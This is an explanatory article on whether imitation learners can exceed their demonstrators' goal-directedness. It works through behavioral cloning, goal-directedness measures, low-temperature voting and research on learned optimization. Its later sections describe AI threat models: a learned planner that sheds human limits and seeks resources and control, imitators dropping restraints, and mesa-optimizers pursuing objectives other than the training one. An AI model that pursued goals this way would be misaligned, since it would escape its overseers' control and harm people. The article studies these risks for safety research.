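# Can a learner become more goal-directed than the demonstrators it imitates?

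## What would it mean for a learner to be more goal-directed than its demonstrators?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act from records of a person or program acting. The person or program is the demonstrator, and the system that learns to predict or reproduce its behavior is the imitator. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example, because a person can easily demonstrate a grasp but a formula that rewards good grasps is hard to design. The paper also lists self-driving cars, helicopters, video games and text generation as uses.

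An imitator learns only from examples of what its demonstrators did, so one might expect it to pursue goals only about as well as they did. Whether this is true matters for AI safety, because large language models begin as imitators of human writing, and many worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue a goal too hard or too far. It is difficult to check because "pursuing goals better" can mean at least four different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

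### Learning to act by predicting actions

Behavioral cloning is the plainest kind of imitation learning, and Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, trace the field back to Dean Pomerleau's original work on it, which concerned autonomous driving. An engineer records pairs of situations and actions and then fits a policy to them, a policy being a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, state the quantity that training minimizes as

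$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, h the history up to the moment of choice, g the task, a the action the demonstrator took, and π_θ the policy with adjustable parameters θ. The formula is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action, averaged over the records.

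Suppose a club chess player, Vera, has met the same position in a hundred games. She captured a knight in seventy of them and retreated in thirty. A network that gives the capture a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on these records. A network that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.935, which is worse than the 0.693 of an even guess. These losses would be the same even if the capture were the better move and Vera retreated only when she was tired, because the formula doesn't take into account who won.

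Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, has a different target. Gao and colleagues write it as the expected sum of discounted rewards, which includes no demonstrated actions. Cloning doesn't assume that the demonstrator is any good. Foster and colleagues stress that their demonstrator follows an arbitrary policy, which need not be optimal, and Gavenski and colleagues write "teacher" instead of the customary "expert".

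So the loss trains the network to imitate Vera as she is, including her lapses, but only on the positions in the records. In other positions the network has to extrapolate, and many different policies fit the records about equally well. One of these policies may reproduce her lapses in new positions, while another may play like her but always try to win. Much of the disagreement is about which of these policies training produces.

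Language-model pretraining has the same form. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, spell out the correspondence. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment does nothing except append the token to the text. Training then picks the policy that maximizes

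$$\sum_{i}\sum_{h} \log \pi(a_h^i \mid x^i, a_{1:h-1}^i)$$

where i runs over documents, h now counts positions in the text, xⁱ is whatever context precedes the sequence, and the rest is the token at position h given the tokens before it. This is the cloning loss with the sign turned round, and Rohatgi and colleagues call it a special case of behavioral cloning.

Vera is one demonstrator, while a pretraining corpus has millions of authors, plus the characters they wrote about. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a base model (a model after pretraining and before any further training) as something like an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Continuing that story well requires some model of what each of them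 wants. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that humans are agents, so a model that imitates humans is imitating agents who have goals.

This makes "more goal-directed than its demonstrators" ambiguous for a language model, but not for a copy of Vera. The comparison could be with the average author in the corpus, the most single-minded one, or whichever one the model is imitating at the moment. A model might easily be more goal-directed than the average author but much less so than the most single-minded one.

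Results about the AI assistants people talk to are weak evidence about what imitation alone produces, because those assistants have had further training after pretraining, usually including reinforcement learning. A demonstrator can also be a search program, such as a chess engine, in which case the process that produced the data already involved planning.

### Four ways to go beyond Vera

If someone trains a network on all of Vera's games and reports that the copy is more goal-directed than she is, they might mean that it gets *better results*, winning more often against the same opponents. Because Vera's mistakes are scattered, a network could leave them out by playing her usual move, and it would then win more games than she does without any new ideas about chess.

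The learner might be *more consistent* than its demonstrators. Vera knows which move serves her aim of winning, but she plays it only seven times in ten. The other times, she is tired or wants to play a showy check. The copy plays the winning move nineteen times in twenty, though it uses the same repertoire of moves as Vera.

Or the copy might have a *longer planning horizon*. Planning means choosing an action because it helps bring about a future outcome that the planner represents, and the planning horizon is how many steps ahead that outcome lies. Vera gives up a pawn for a position she foresees three moves ahead, while the copy gives one up for a position eight moves ahead, which Vera could not have foreseen.

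Finally, being more goal-directed might mean having *fewer limits* on how one pursues a goal. Vera wants to win, but she resigns lost games out of courtesy and accepts a draw when her old teacher offers one. A copy with fewer limits plays on in both cases. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) call the restrained version partial goal-directedness, where the end doesn't justify all means, and note that many ethical principles depend on it, such as the principle that making money is good, but not by fraud.

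Any of these can occur without the others. A copy that looks eight moves ahead but misjudges the resulting positions will lose more games than Vera. A copy could pursue enemy bishops with perfect consistency and still get terrible results at chess. A copy that never resigns may plan no further ahead than she does and play no more consistently. The worry about advanced AI is mostly about a longer planning horizon combined with fewer limits. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for AI systems that use unethical or unsafe means to pursue a longer-term goal. Better results are the easiest of the four to measure, but on their own they are rather poor evidence of either a longer horizon or fewer limits.

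### Scoring goal-directedness from behavior

Consistency, at least, can be measured in practice. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much ascribing the goal improves the prediction.

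To compute it, choose a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average utility that some policy could attain, find the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies form a comparison set that runs from blind guessing to flawless pursuit of U, so that a clumsy agent can still count as having the goal. Then pick the member of the set that best predicts what the real policy does, and ask how much better it predicts than a uniform guess:

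$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Π_U is the set of comparison policies, D runs over the decisions, Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. For a single decision, each comparison policy takes an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β sets how rational the policy is, from random choice at zero to perfect choice at infinity.

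With two actions, we can compute the score by hand. Suppose one action is always better than the other by the same margin, and the policy picks it with probability p. A comparison policy that picks it with probability q predicts this behavior with an average log-probability of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is highest at q = p, where it equals −H(p). Here H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the choice. An even guess gets −ln 2, so the score is ln 2 − H(p).

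| Probability of the better action | Entropy (nats) | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 |

The row for 0.8 matches an example in the paper, a mouse that moves toward a piece of cheese four times out of five. The row for 0.7 matches Vera, if the capture was the better move. Her entropy of 0.611 is also the lowest loss that any clone of her can reach on that position, so a clone that reaches it has exactly her score.

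A copy that plays the capture with probability 0.95 scores six times as high as she does. Low-temperature sampling, which draws the most probable outputs even more often than the model predicts, may be enough to produce such a copy. In this example, the planning horizon is one step throughout the table, so the rise in the score comes entirely from greater consistency.

A theorem in the same paper makes the horizon even harder to infer. If a choice affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the choice scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent that is goal-directed toward next week must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow. The reverse doesn't follow, so a high score for tomorrow could come from either a far-sighted or a short-sighted agent.

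Other properties of the score affect how to compare an imitator with its demonstrator. A policy that reliably loses gets as high a score as one that reliably wins, since both are equally predictable from the utility function. The score also depends on which outcomes the analyst measures. If these are the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model against the text it outputs would tell us little. Similarly, the score would not show that a learner has fewer limits than its demonstrator unless the measured outcomes included whatever those limits protect. Finally, the score is an average over the situations a policy gets itself into, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their opening moves lead to different situations. A fair comparison would put Vera and her copy in the same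 positions.

They tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff, using policies they constructed rather than policies learned from a demonstrator. As they mixed more random moves into an optimal policy, the score for the true reward fell toward zero. It also fell when they kept the policy optimal but made the goal region larger. More policies reach a larger goal region, so reaching it is weaker evidence of goal-directedness.

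Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take a different approach, which needs no utility function given in advance. They ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions, and in particular for many sparse ones, which put reward on only a few states or transitions. Formally they compare ways of generating policies. One draws a policy uniformly at random. Another draws a sparse reward function at random and then takes a policy that is near-optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

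$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{optimal for a random sparse reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{drawn uniformly})}$$

The denominator can also be the chance of getting π₀ from a reward function with values everywhere, which isolates the contribution of sparsity. Computing these probabilities directly is infeasible in most environments, so the ratio is estimated by training a classifier to guess which procedure a policy came from. If the two procedures are equally common in the training data and the classifier assigns probability c to the sparse one, then G = c/(1 − c).

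For example, a corridor of ten squares with a choice of left or right on each has 1,024 deterministic policies, so a uniform draw yields "right everywhere" with probability 1/1,024. If we instead flip a coin to place a reward on one of the two end squares and solve for the best policy, we get "right everywhere" with probability 1/2. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 512. A policy that mixes left and right is optimal for neither reward, so it scores zero.

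Sparsity serves as a stand-in for simplicity, since it excludes complicated reward functions that would fit any behavior. It also makes distance matter. If the only reward is nine squares away, a near-optimal policy has to head for it from there, so Xu and Rivera expect such policies to be far-sighted. MEG does not have this emphasis on distant rewards. The two measures also give different results on the two-action example. A policy that always picks the better action gets the top MEG score, but on Xu and Rivera's measure it gets a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, because every deterministic policy is equally likely when choices are one-step and rewards are drawn independently.

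Their test on a language model is more tentative. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on worked mathematics problems, computing the loss either on all tokens or on only one or ten random tokens per sequence. A classifier could use the models' activations to tell these versions apart, even on a second dataset. Both kinds of training were supervised prediction of existing text, without reward, so the link to sparse rewards is an analogy. The result shows that sparse training leaves a recognizable trace, but not that it produces a planner. They also speculate that pretraining, which gives a very dense signal by correcting the model at every token, might yield a capable model that isn't goal-directed. If they are right, there is less reason to worry about imitators.

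(Everitt and colleagues object that measures like these mix goal-directedness with ability, and they score performance against what the agent's own capabilities would allow.)

### Planning or a good memory

Suppose Vera's copy sacrifices a rook and gives checkmate five moves later. It may have represented the checkmate and sacrificed the rook to reach it, or it may have learned to play this sacrifice in this position because Vera once did. For any finite set of positions, a policy that looked up a planner's moves in a table would behave identically to the planner and get the same score on both measures. Testing the copy on new positions helps, since a bare table fails on them, but a good rule of thumb can work on them too, so behavior can make memorization less plausible but cannot show that the copy plans.

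Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, or behave well while pursuing some other goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, move through grids to a goal square. When they left a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went toward it. Getting the key could be a second goal, or the model could have picked up a habit from text in which keys open doors. We can't tell which from the moves alone.

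Researchers therefore look inside the network. They can do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover sequences of several planned moves and a rough map of the grid showing the positions of the agent and the goal. A similar test on Vera's copy would use its activations before the sacrifice to predict the square where checkmate will happen.

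A successful probe suggests planning but doesn't prove it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe may also be detecting stored facts about how the environment is connected, or may itself have learned to work out the answer from information that the network never combines.

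Researchers therefore also intervene, changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. If overwriting the supposed checkmate square makes the copy play a different move that suits the new square, then the representation helped determine the move. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls what probes detect "planning-compatible representations" and what interventions establish "causally active planning sites". At least some networks have the causal kind. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the directions its probes had learned in a network that plays box-pushing puzzles to write a worse plan into the activations, and the network carried out that plan. However, that network learned from reward and had no demonstrators to surpass.

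## Can a learner outperform everyone it copies without planning further?

An imitator that leaves out its demonstrators' scattered mistakes can get better results than they do without planning further. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. They say an imitator achieves "transcendence" when it earns more reward than its best demonstrator, and they first prove that a perfect imitator never achieves it.

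### Why an exact copy is only average

Suppose k players from Vera's chess club supply the training data. In position x, player i chooses move y with probability f_i(y | x), and for each position in the records a fair lottery decides which player makes the move. The frequency of each move is then the average of the players' probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

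The cloning loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these frequencies, just as the loss of Vera's clone was lowest at 0.7. Therefore, with unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, the best imitator is f̄.

Now give each move a reward r(x, y), and let R(f) be the average reward of policy f over the test positions. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so

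$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The copy earns what the players earn on average, so it can match the best of them only if they all earn the same.

Besides unlimited data and an unrestricted network, the result assumes that every position has some chance of appearing in the training data, that all players face the same mix of positions, and that the lottery gives each player an equal chance in every position. Zhang and colleagues note that without the equal chances, an imitator might outperform its best demonstrator. A real network has limited data, and in positions missing from the records it need not behave like an average of any players.

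The theorem also applies to single moves, not whole games. Suppose Vera plays every opening well and every endgame badly, her clubmate Boris does the reverse, and winning requires playing both well, so neither ever wins. A copy that chooses at random which player to imitate, separately for each phase, plays both well in one game out of four, so it outperforms both players without any new skill. However, a network that reads the whole game so far can often tell who is playing. A good opening points to Vera, so a faithful copy would then play the endgame as badly as she does.

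### Low temperature as a vote

Zhang and colleagues' way around the theorem is to leave the training alone and change how the imitator draws its moves. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write low-temperature sampling as

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5, a capture that Vera plays with probability 0.70 gets 0.84, and at about 0.29 it gets the 0.95 of her more consistent copy. As τ approaches zero, only the most probable move is left.

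Sampling at a low temperature from the average of many players amounts to a vote. Each player divides one vote among the moves in proportion to how often they would play them, and the move with the largest total wins. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at every sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator exactly when always playing the winning move does.

A move can win the vote without being any player's most frequent choice. Suppose Vera plays one blunder 60% of the time and the correct move 40% of the time, while Boris plays a different blunder 60% of the time and the same correct move 40% of the time. On average, each blunder gets 30% and the correct move gets 40%, so the correct move always wins the vote even though both players usually blunder.

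Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low temperature lets the imitator outperform its demonstrators in two idealized cases. In the first, a single demonstrator plays perfectly except that, with probability ρ, they pick a move at random. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, one of them best, and ρ is 0.9. The best move gets a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 and every other move gets 0.03. At temperature zero the imitator always picks the most probable move, so it plays perfectly even though the demonstrator plays at random nine times in ten.

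The other case has several specialists. Each plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all the others. With ten specialists and 30 legal moves the numbers come out the same: the one player who knows the position adds 0.1 to the best move, and the other nine spread their votes evenly. The imitator then plays perfectly everywhere, which beats every specialist as long as the test includes at least two kinds of position. (With only one kind, its specialist is already perfect.)

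Both proofs depend heavily on ignorant demonstrators making random errors. If the nine players who don't know the position instead share a bad rule of thumb, they outvote the one who does.

### Chess networks that outplay their data

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues took about a billion human games from Lichess, a free online chess server. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on those by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned only by imitation, predicting the next character in the written record of a game. The record includes the result, but the networks were given no ratings, reward, board or rules. Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

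At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed their demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 isn't like a noisy player rated 2000. To check this, they measured the spread of players' moves in positions that occur more than a hundred times in a sample of a million games. Their measure was entropy divided by its maximum for the number of legal moves. The spread was greatest in the data from players rated up to 1000 and smallest in the data from players rated up to 1500.

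This is weak evidence for the explanation. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measure covers mainly openings and endgames, and there are only three datasets to compare. Moves can also vary because players prefer different but equally good ones, and a vote among those doesn't improve play. All three networks ended up at about the same level, which would also happen if a network of this size, playing without seeing the board, couldn't get much beyond 1500 from any such data.

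A simpler experiment controlled diversity directly. Five artificial demonstrators sorted random points into ten classes, each using its own distorted version of the correct rule, and a linear model learned from their labels. The model beat the best of the five when their distortions were large and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved several pretrained language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test. This shows only that low temperature helps, because nobody knows how well the people who wrote those models' training text would have scored.

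The chess gains come mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 games played at the lowest temperature by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. For each of the network's moves, they also drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.80% to 39.95%, but in some positions by more than 5 points. The network chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1.

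So even at its best the network missed the engine's top move seven times in ten, and it seems to have improved more by avoiding blunders than by seeing further ahead. The positions that Zhang and colleagues print are consistent with this. In one, the queen can take a bishop or a rook but would be lost on the next turn, and lowering the temperature removes those captures. Many players rated 1000 would see that danger when playing well. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

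### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose every position offers two moves. In 90% of positions, each player finds the better one with probability 0.7. In the other 10%, a misconception common in the club lowers this to 0.4. Each player then scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, and so does an exact copy of them all. Lowering the temperature changes the copy's chance of finding the better move as follows:

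| Temperature | Ordinary positions | Misconception positions | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| toward 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |

The copy ends up far better than any player, but it fails every position in which the club shares a misconception, while the players got four in ten of those right. Voting removes errors that vary from player to player, but it makes the copy repeat shared errors every time. This loss is hard to see in the average score because the gains are so much larger.

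In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that real majorities fall short of this because shared evidence, concepts and methods lead many people into the same error. If voters are more often competent than misled, the majority's accuracy in a very large group approaches the share of problems on which the common influences favor the right answer, plus half the share on which they favor neither answer. In the club that share is 0.90.

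Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, studied the same split between easy and hard questions when one language model answers each question repeatedly and the answers are put to a vote. With GPT-3.5, which had further training after pretraining, accuracy on some tests first rose and then fell as they added votes, because extra votes soon stopped helping on the easy questions but kept lowering accuracy on the hard ones. For the chess club, their formula gives about 43 as the best number of votes. The score there is just under 0.91, and it falls slightly as more votes are added.

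Shared errors are common in language models. The following results all involve models trained further after pretraining, so they bear only on voting. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers per question from two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Taking the majority answer lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Overall accuracy still rose a little, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because accuracy rose a great deal on a few questions.

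Different models often make the same errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that turning on a reasoning mode in otherwise unchanged models made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to agree in all ten comparisons.

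### Long plans made of short steps

A limit on how far ahead people can see is a shared error of this kind. Suppose a rook sacrifice wins by force after eight moves, but nobody in the club looks more than three moves ahead. They all think it wastes the rook, and they play it one time in a hundred, by accident. An exact copy plays it equally often, while a copy at low temperature never plays it. Voting can only promote moves that the players already favor for some reason, so it cannot find a move whose only benefit comes later than any of them can see.

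But a vote can make a player look more far-sighted than it is. For example, each step of a different eight-move plan might make sense to anyone who looks three moves ahead, and each player might find each step with probability 0.7. A single player would then complete the plan with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, while the vote would complete it every time. An observer who sees only the results might conclude that the copy plans eight moves ahead, though none of its choices requires looking more than three ahead. Completing longer tasks is therefore weak evidence of a longer planning horizon, unless some step makes sense only given the distant outcome.

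The gain in consistency is real, though, and it raises the copy's maximum entropy goal-directedness, as it did for the more consistent copy of Vera.

Voting can also make a copy more or less restrained than its demonstrators, depending on how common the restraint is. If three in ten players resign a lost position out of courtesy and the rest play on, a copy that follows the majority never resigns. If seven in ten resign, it always does. The same would hold for any restraint that people observe only some of the time, because at low temperature the copy would observe it always or never. Zhang and colleagues did not measure anything like this, but it follows from the arithmetic, and an imitator could lose its demonstrators' limits this way without any change in its goals or foresight.

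### Sharpening whole sequences

Ordinary low-temperature sampling sharpens one choice at a time. Karan and Du point out that sharpening the probabilities of whole sequences gives different results, because it accounts for where each choice leads.

Suppose one first move leads to a single line of play with a probability of 0.4, and another leads to three lines with a probability of 0.2 each. The second move is more probable overall, at 0.6 against 0.4. Sampling moves at a temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers, giving 0.36 against 0.16, so the second move is chosen even more often. If we instead square the probability of each complete line and then add up the results for each move, the second move gets 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 and the first gets 0.16. The first move now comes out ahead because it leads to the most probable line.

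Adding up every possible continuation of a text would take far too long, so Karan and Du approximate the sum. Their program generates a stretch of text, goes back to a random point, and writes a new continuation. It tends to keep whichever version is more probable under the original model, then repeats the process many times. With their settings, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The method uses no reward and no further training.

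On a set of competition mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with the whole-sequence method. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 78.5%. Most of the improvement came from lowering the temperature, and taking whole sequences into account added about 6 points.

Karan and Du describe their method as having an implicit bias toward planning. In a sense this is right, since the program keeps or drops a word partly because of the text that follows it. However, the sampling program does the looking ahead by trying out continuations, and the network itself is unchanged. The program also selects only for text to which the model assigns high probability, which tends to be correct on these problems. If the whole community of authors that the model imitates would probably write the wrong proof, the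 method will favor it.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

So far the imitator has weighted every demonstrator equally on every question. In practice, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *skill selection* for what an imitator can gain from this difference. The paper distinguishes it from *skill denoising*, which removes scattered errors by voting, and *skill generalization*, which combines what different demonstrators know to answer questions that none of them could.

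Abreu and colleagues tested all three with invented facts, which no model could have learned beforehand. They built a network of about 54,500 facts linking 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities. Each simulated demonstrator knew some of the facts and, in most experiments, held false beliefs about the rest. The demonstrators wrote paragraphs stating what they believed, and the researchers trained small pretrained language models to predict these paragraphs, again without any reward.

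In the denoising experiment, each demonstrator knew as little as 20% of the facts, and its false beliefs were random substitutions, such as one country for another. With 100 demonstrators, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single demonstrator. This experiment confirms the theory more cleanly than the chess experiment does, because the errors were random by design.

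Selection can beat the averaging result without any change in temperature. Suppose Vera finds the right move in 90% of endgames and 50% of openings, while Boris does the reverse. On an equal mix of the two, each scores 0.7, and a copy that gives them equal weight also scores 0.7. But if Vera supplies 80% of the endgame records and Boris 80% of the opening records, the copy scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact copy can beat both only if

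$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\right] > 0$$

where r_x(f_a) is the expected reward of demonstrator a on input x, and g(a | x) is the share of the records on x that comes from a. In words, each demonstrator has to supply more of the data where it is better.

In the experiment, the demonstrators knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in a few subjects, and wrote more about the subjects they knew. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect with enough demonstrators, and it improved as the demonstrators kept more strictly to their own subjects. The false beliefs seem to have been random here too, so voting may account for part of this result. A harder test would give all the non-specialists the same false belief and see whether the specialists' greater output could overcome it.

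A learning method can favor the better demonstrators even when the data don't. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) trained a policy while estimating, without using reward, how skilled each demonstrator was in each situation. On simulated and real tasks, including robot control and chess, their method did better than competing ones in 21 of 23 settings, and its policy could outperform even the best demonstrator.

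Generalization comes closest to a longer planning horizon, because the learner completes a chain of steps that no demonstrator could. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that require two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, where one demonstrator knew the screenwriter and another knew the award. The model had trained on each individual fact, plus 80,000 questions for which one demonstrator knew both facts. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37%. When the model could write the intermediate answer first, it got more than 60%.

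They explain this result with an argument from simplicity. A learner could store the answer to each of the 80,000 joint questions separately, or it could store the 54,500 single facts and a rule for joining them. If the rule is short, the second option takes less storage, and it also answers questions that combine facts from different demonstrators. But the model got two thirds of those questions wrong even though it had learned nearly all the single facts, so training mostly failed to find the shorter solution available.

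The new answers also did not require longer chains of facts than the demonstrators used. Each demonstrator could already join two facts within its own subject, and the model learned to do the same across subjects. To test whether an imitator can build longer chains than its demonstrators did, one could train it only on questions that require joining two facts, then ask it questions that require joining five.

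Abreu and colleagues leave what they call skill discovery out of their taxonomy and encourage others to study it. An imitator that learned to look eight moves ahead from players who look three ahead would presumably count as skill discovery, since no player has that skill and no combination of their votes or specialties would produce it.

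## Does compression favor a planner over a copy of a bounded human?

The way a copy learns might make it see further ahead than every player in Vera's club, which votes and pooled knowledge can't do. In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger argued that a learner may plan further ahead than its demonstrators because a planner without their limits is easier to describe than one with them.

Suppose a flexible model learns to imitate human decisions and is biased toward simple explanations. People decide partly by planning, so a good explanation of their decisions will include a planning process, and the model should learn something close to that process, though probably not an exact copy. A person plans only so far ahead, or cares about an outcome only up to a point, and the model may learn a version without these limits. Krueger worried that such a planner would seek resources and control, which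 help with almost any goal.

The argument applies to any demonstrator, human or not, whose choices look like long-range planning. Krueger was quite unsure how much the problem matters, and granted that a slightly wrong copy of human planning may be harmless. Krueger worried about planning that is better than any human's, and thought it was simpler than human planning by most reasonable measures.

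### Why a planner makes a short explanation

A preference for simple explanations has an exact form, which Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, take from work that Ray Solomonoff began in 1960. Treat each possible explanation of the demonstrator's behavior as a program ν that gives a probability for every action. Before seeing any data, give it the weight

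$$w(\nu) = 2^{-\ell(\nu)}$$

where ℓ(ν) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each observed action, multiply the weight by the probability that the program gave to that action. The ideal learner then predicts by averaging all the programs according to their weights. No computer can run this procedure in full, and neural networks approximate it only loosely, but it makes Krueger's argument precise enough to check.

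Suppose we want to explain 10,000 of Vera's moves, each from a position with 30 legal moves. A table of her moves needs log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, for each entry, or 49,000 bits in total. A program that contains the rules of chess, a rough way to evaluate positions and a search through the next three moves might take 5,000 bits, plus the bits needed to record the moves it fails to predict. If it predicts her moves reasonably well, the program and its corrections together are much shorter than the table. The program also predicts her move in a 10,001st position, which the table doesn't cover.

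The last point supports the related claim that an imitator has to compute much as a goal-directed agent does if it is to generalize at all. Unless it found some shortcut that works without planning, it is hard to see how else it could predict what a person with a goal would do in a new situation. But this is a reason to expect only as much goal-directedness as the demonstrator has. Vera would win more games if she became a better thinker, but a copy of her that became a better predictor would, ideally, predict the same Vera more accurately.

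Real networks don't always generalize in this ideal way. A network that encounters a kind of resource absent from the demonstrations might acquire it, leave it alone or burn it, and the training loss doesn't determine which.

### Search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known account of why training might produce a planner that nobody asked for. A system is an optimizer, in the paper's terms, if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer. A trained network that is an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because the training process above it is an optimizer too.

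The network's objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for either doors or red things. Both objectives work equally well until a maze has a blue door.

Most of their discussion concerns reinforcement learning, but several of their reasons for expecting mesa-optimizers carry over to imitation. One is variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Let P be the number of bits that training can supply, N the number of different kinds of situation, and f(x) the cost of producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. If each kind of situation needs a completely different policy, training has to divide its remaining effort among them, while the network can apply all of its own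 search to the situation at hand. The best amount of search is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

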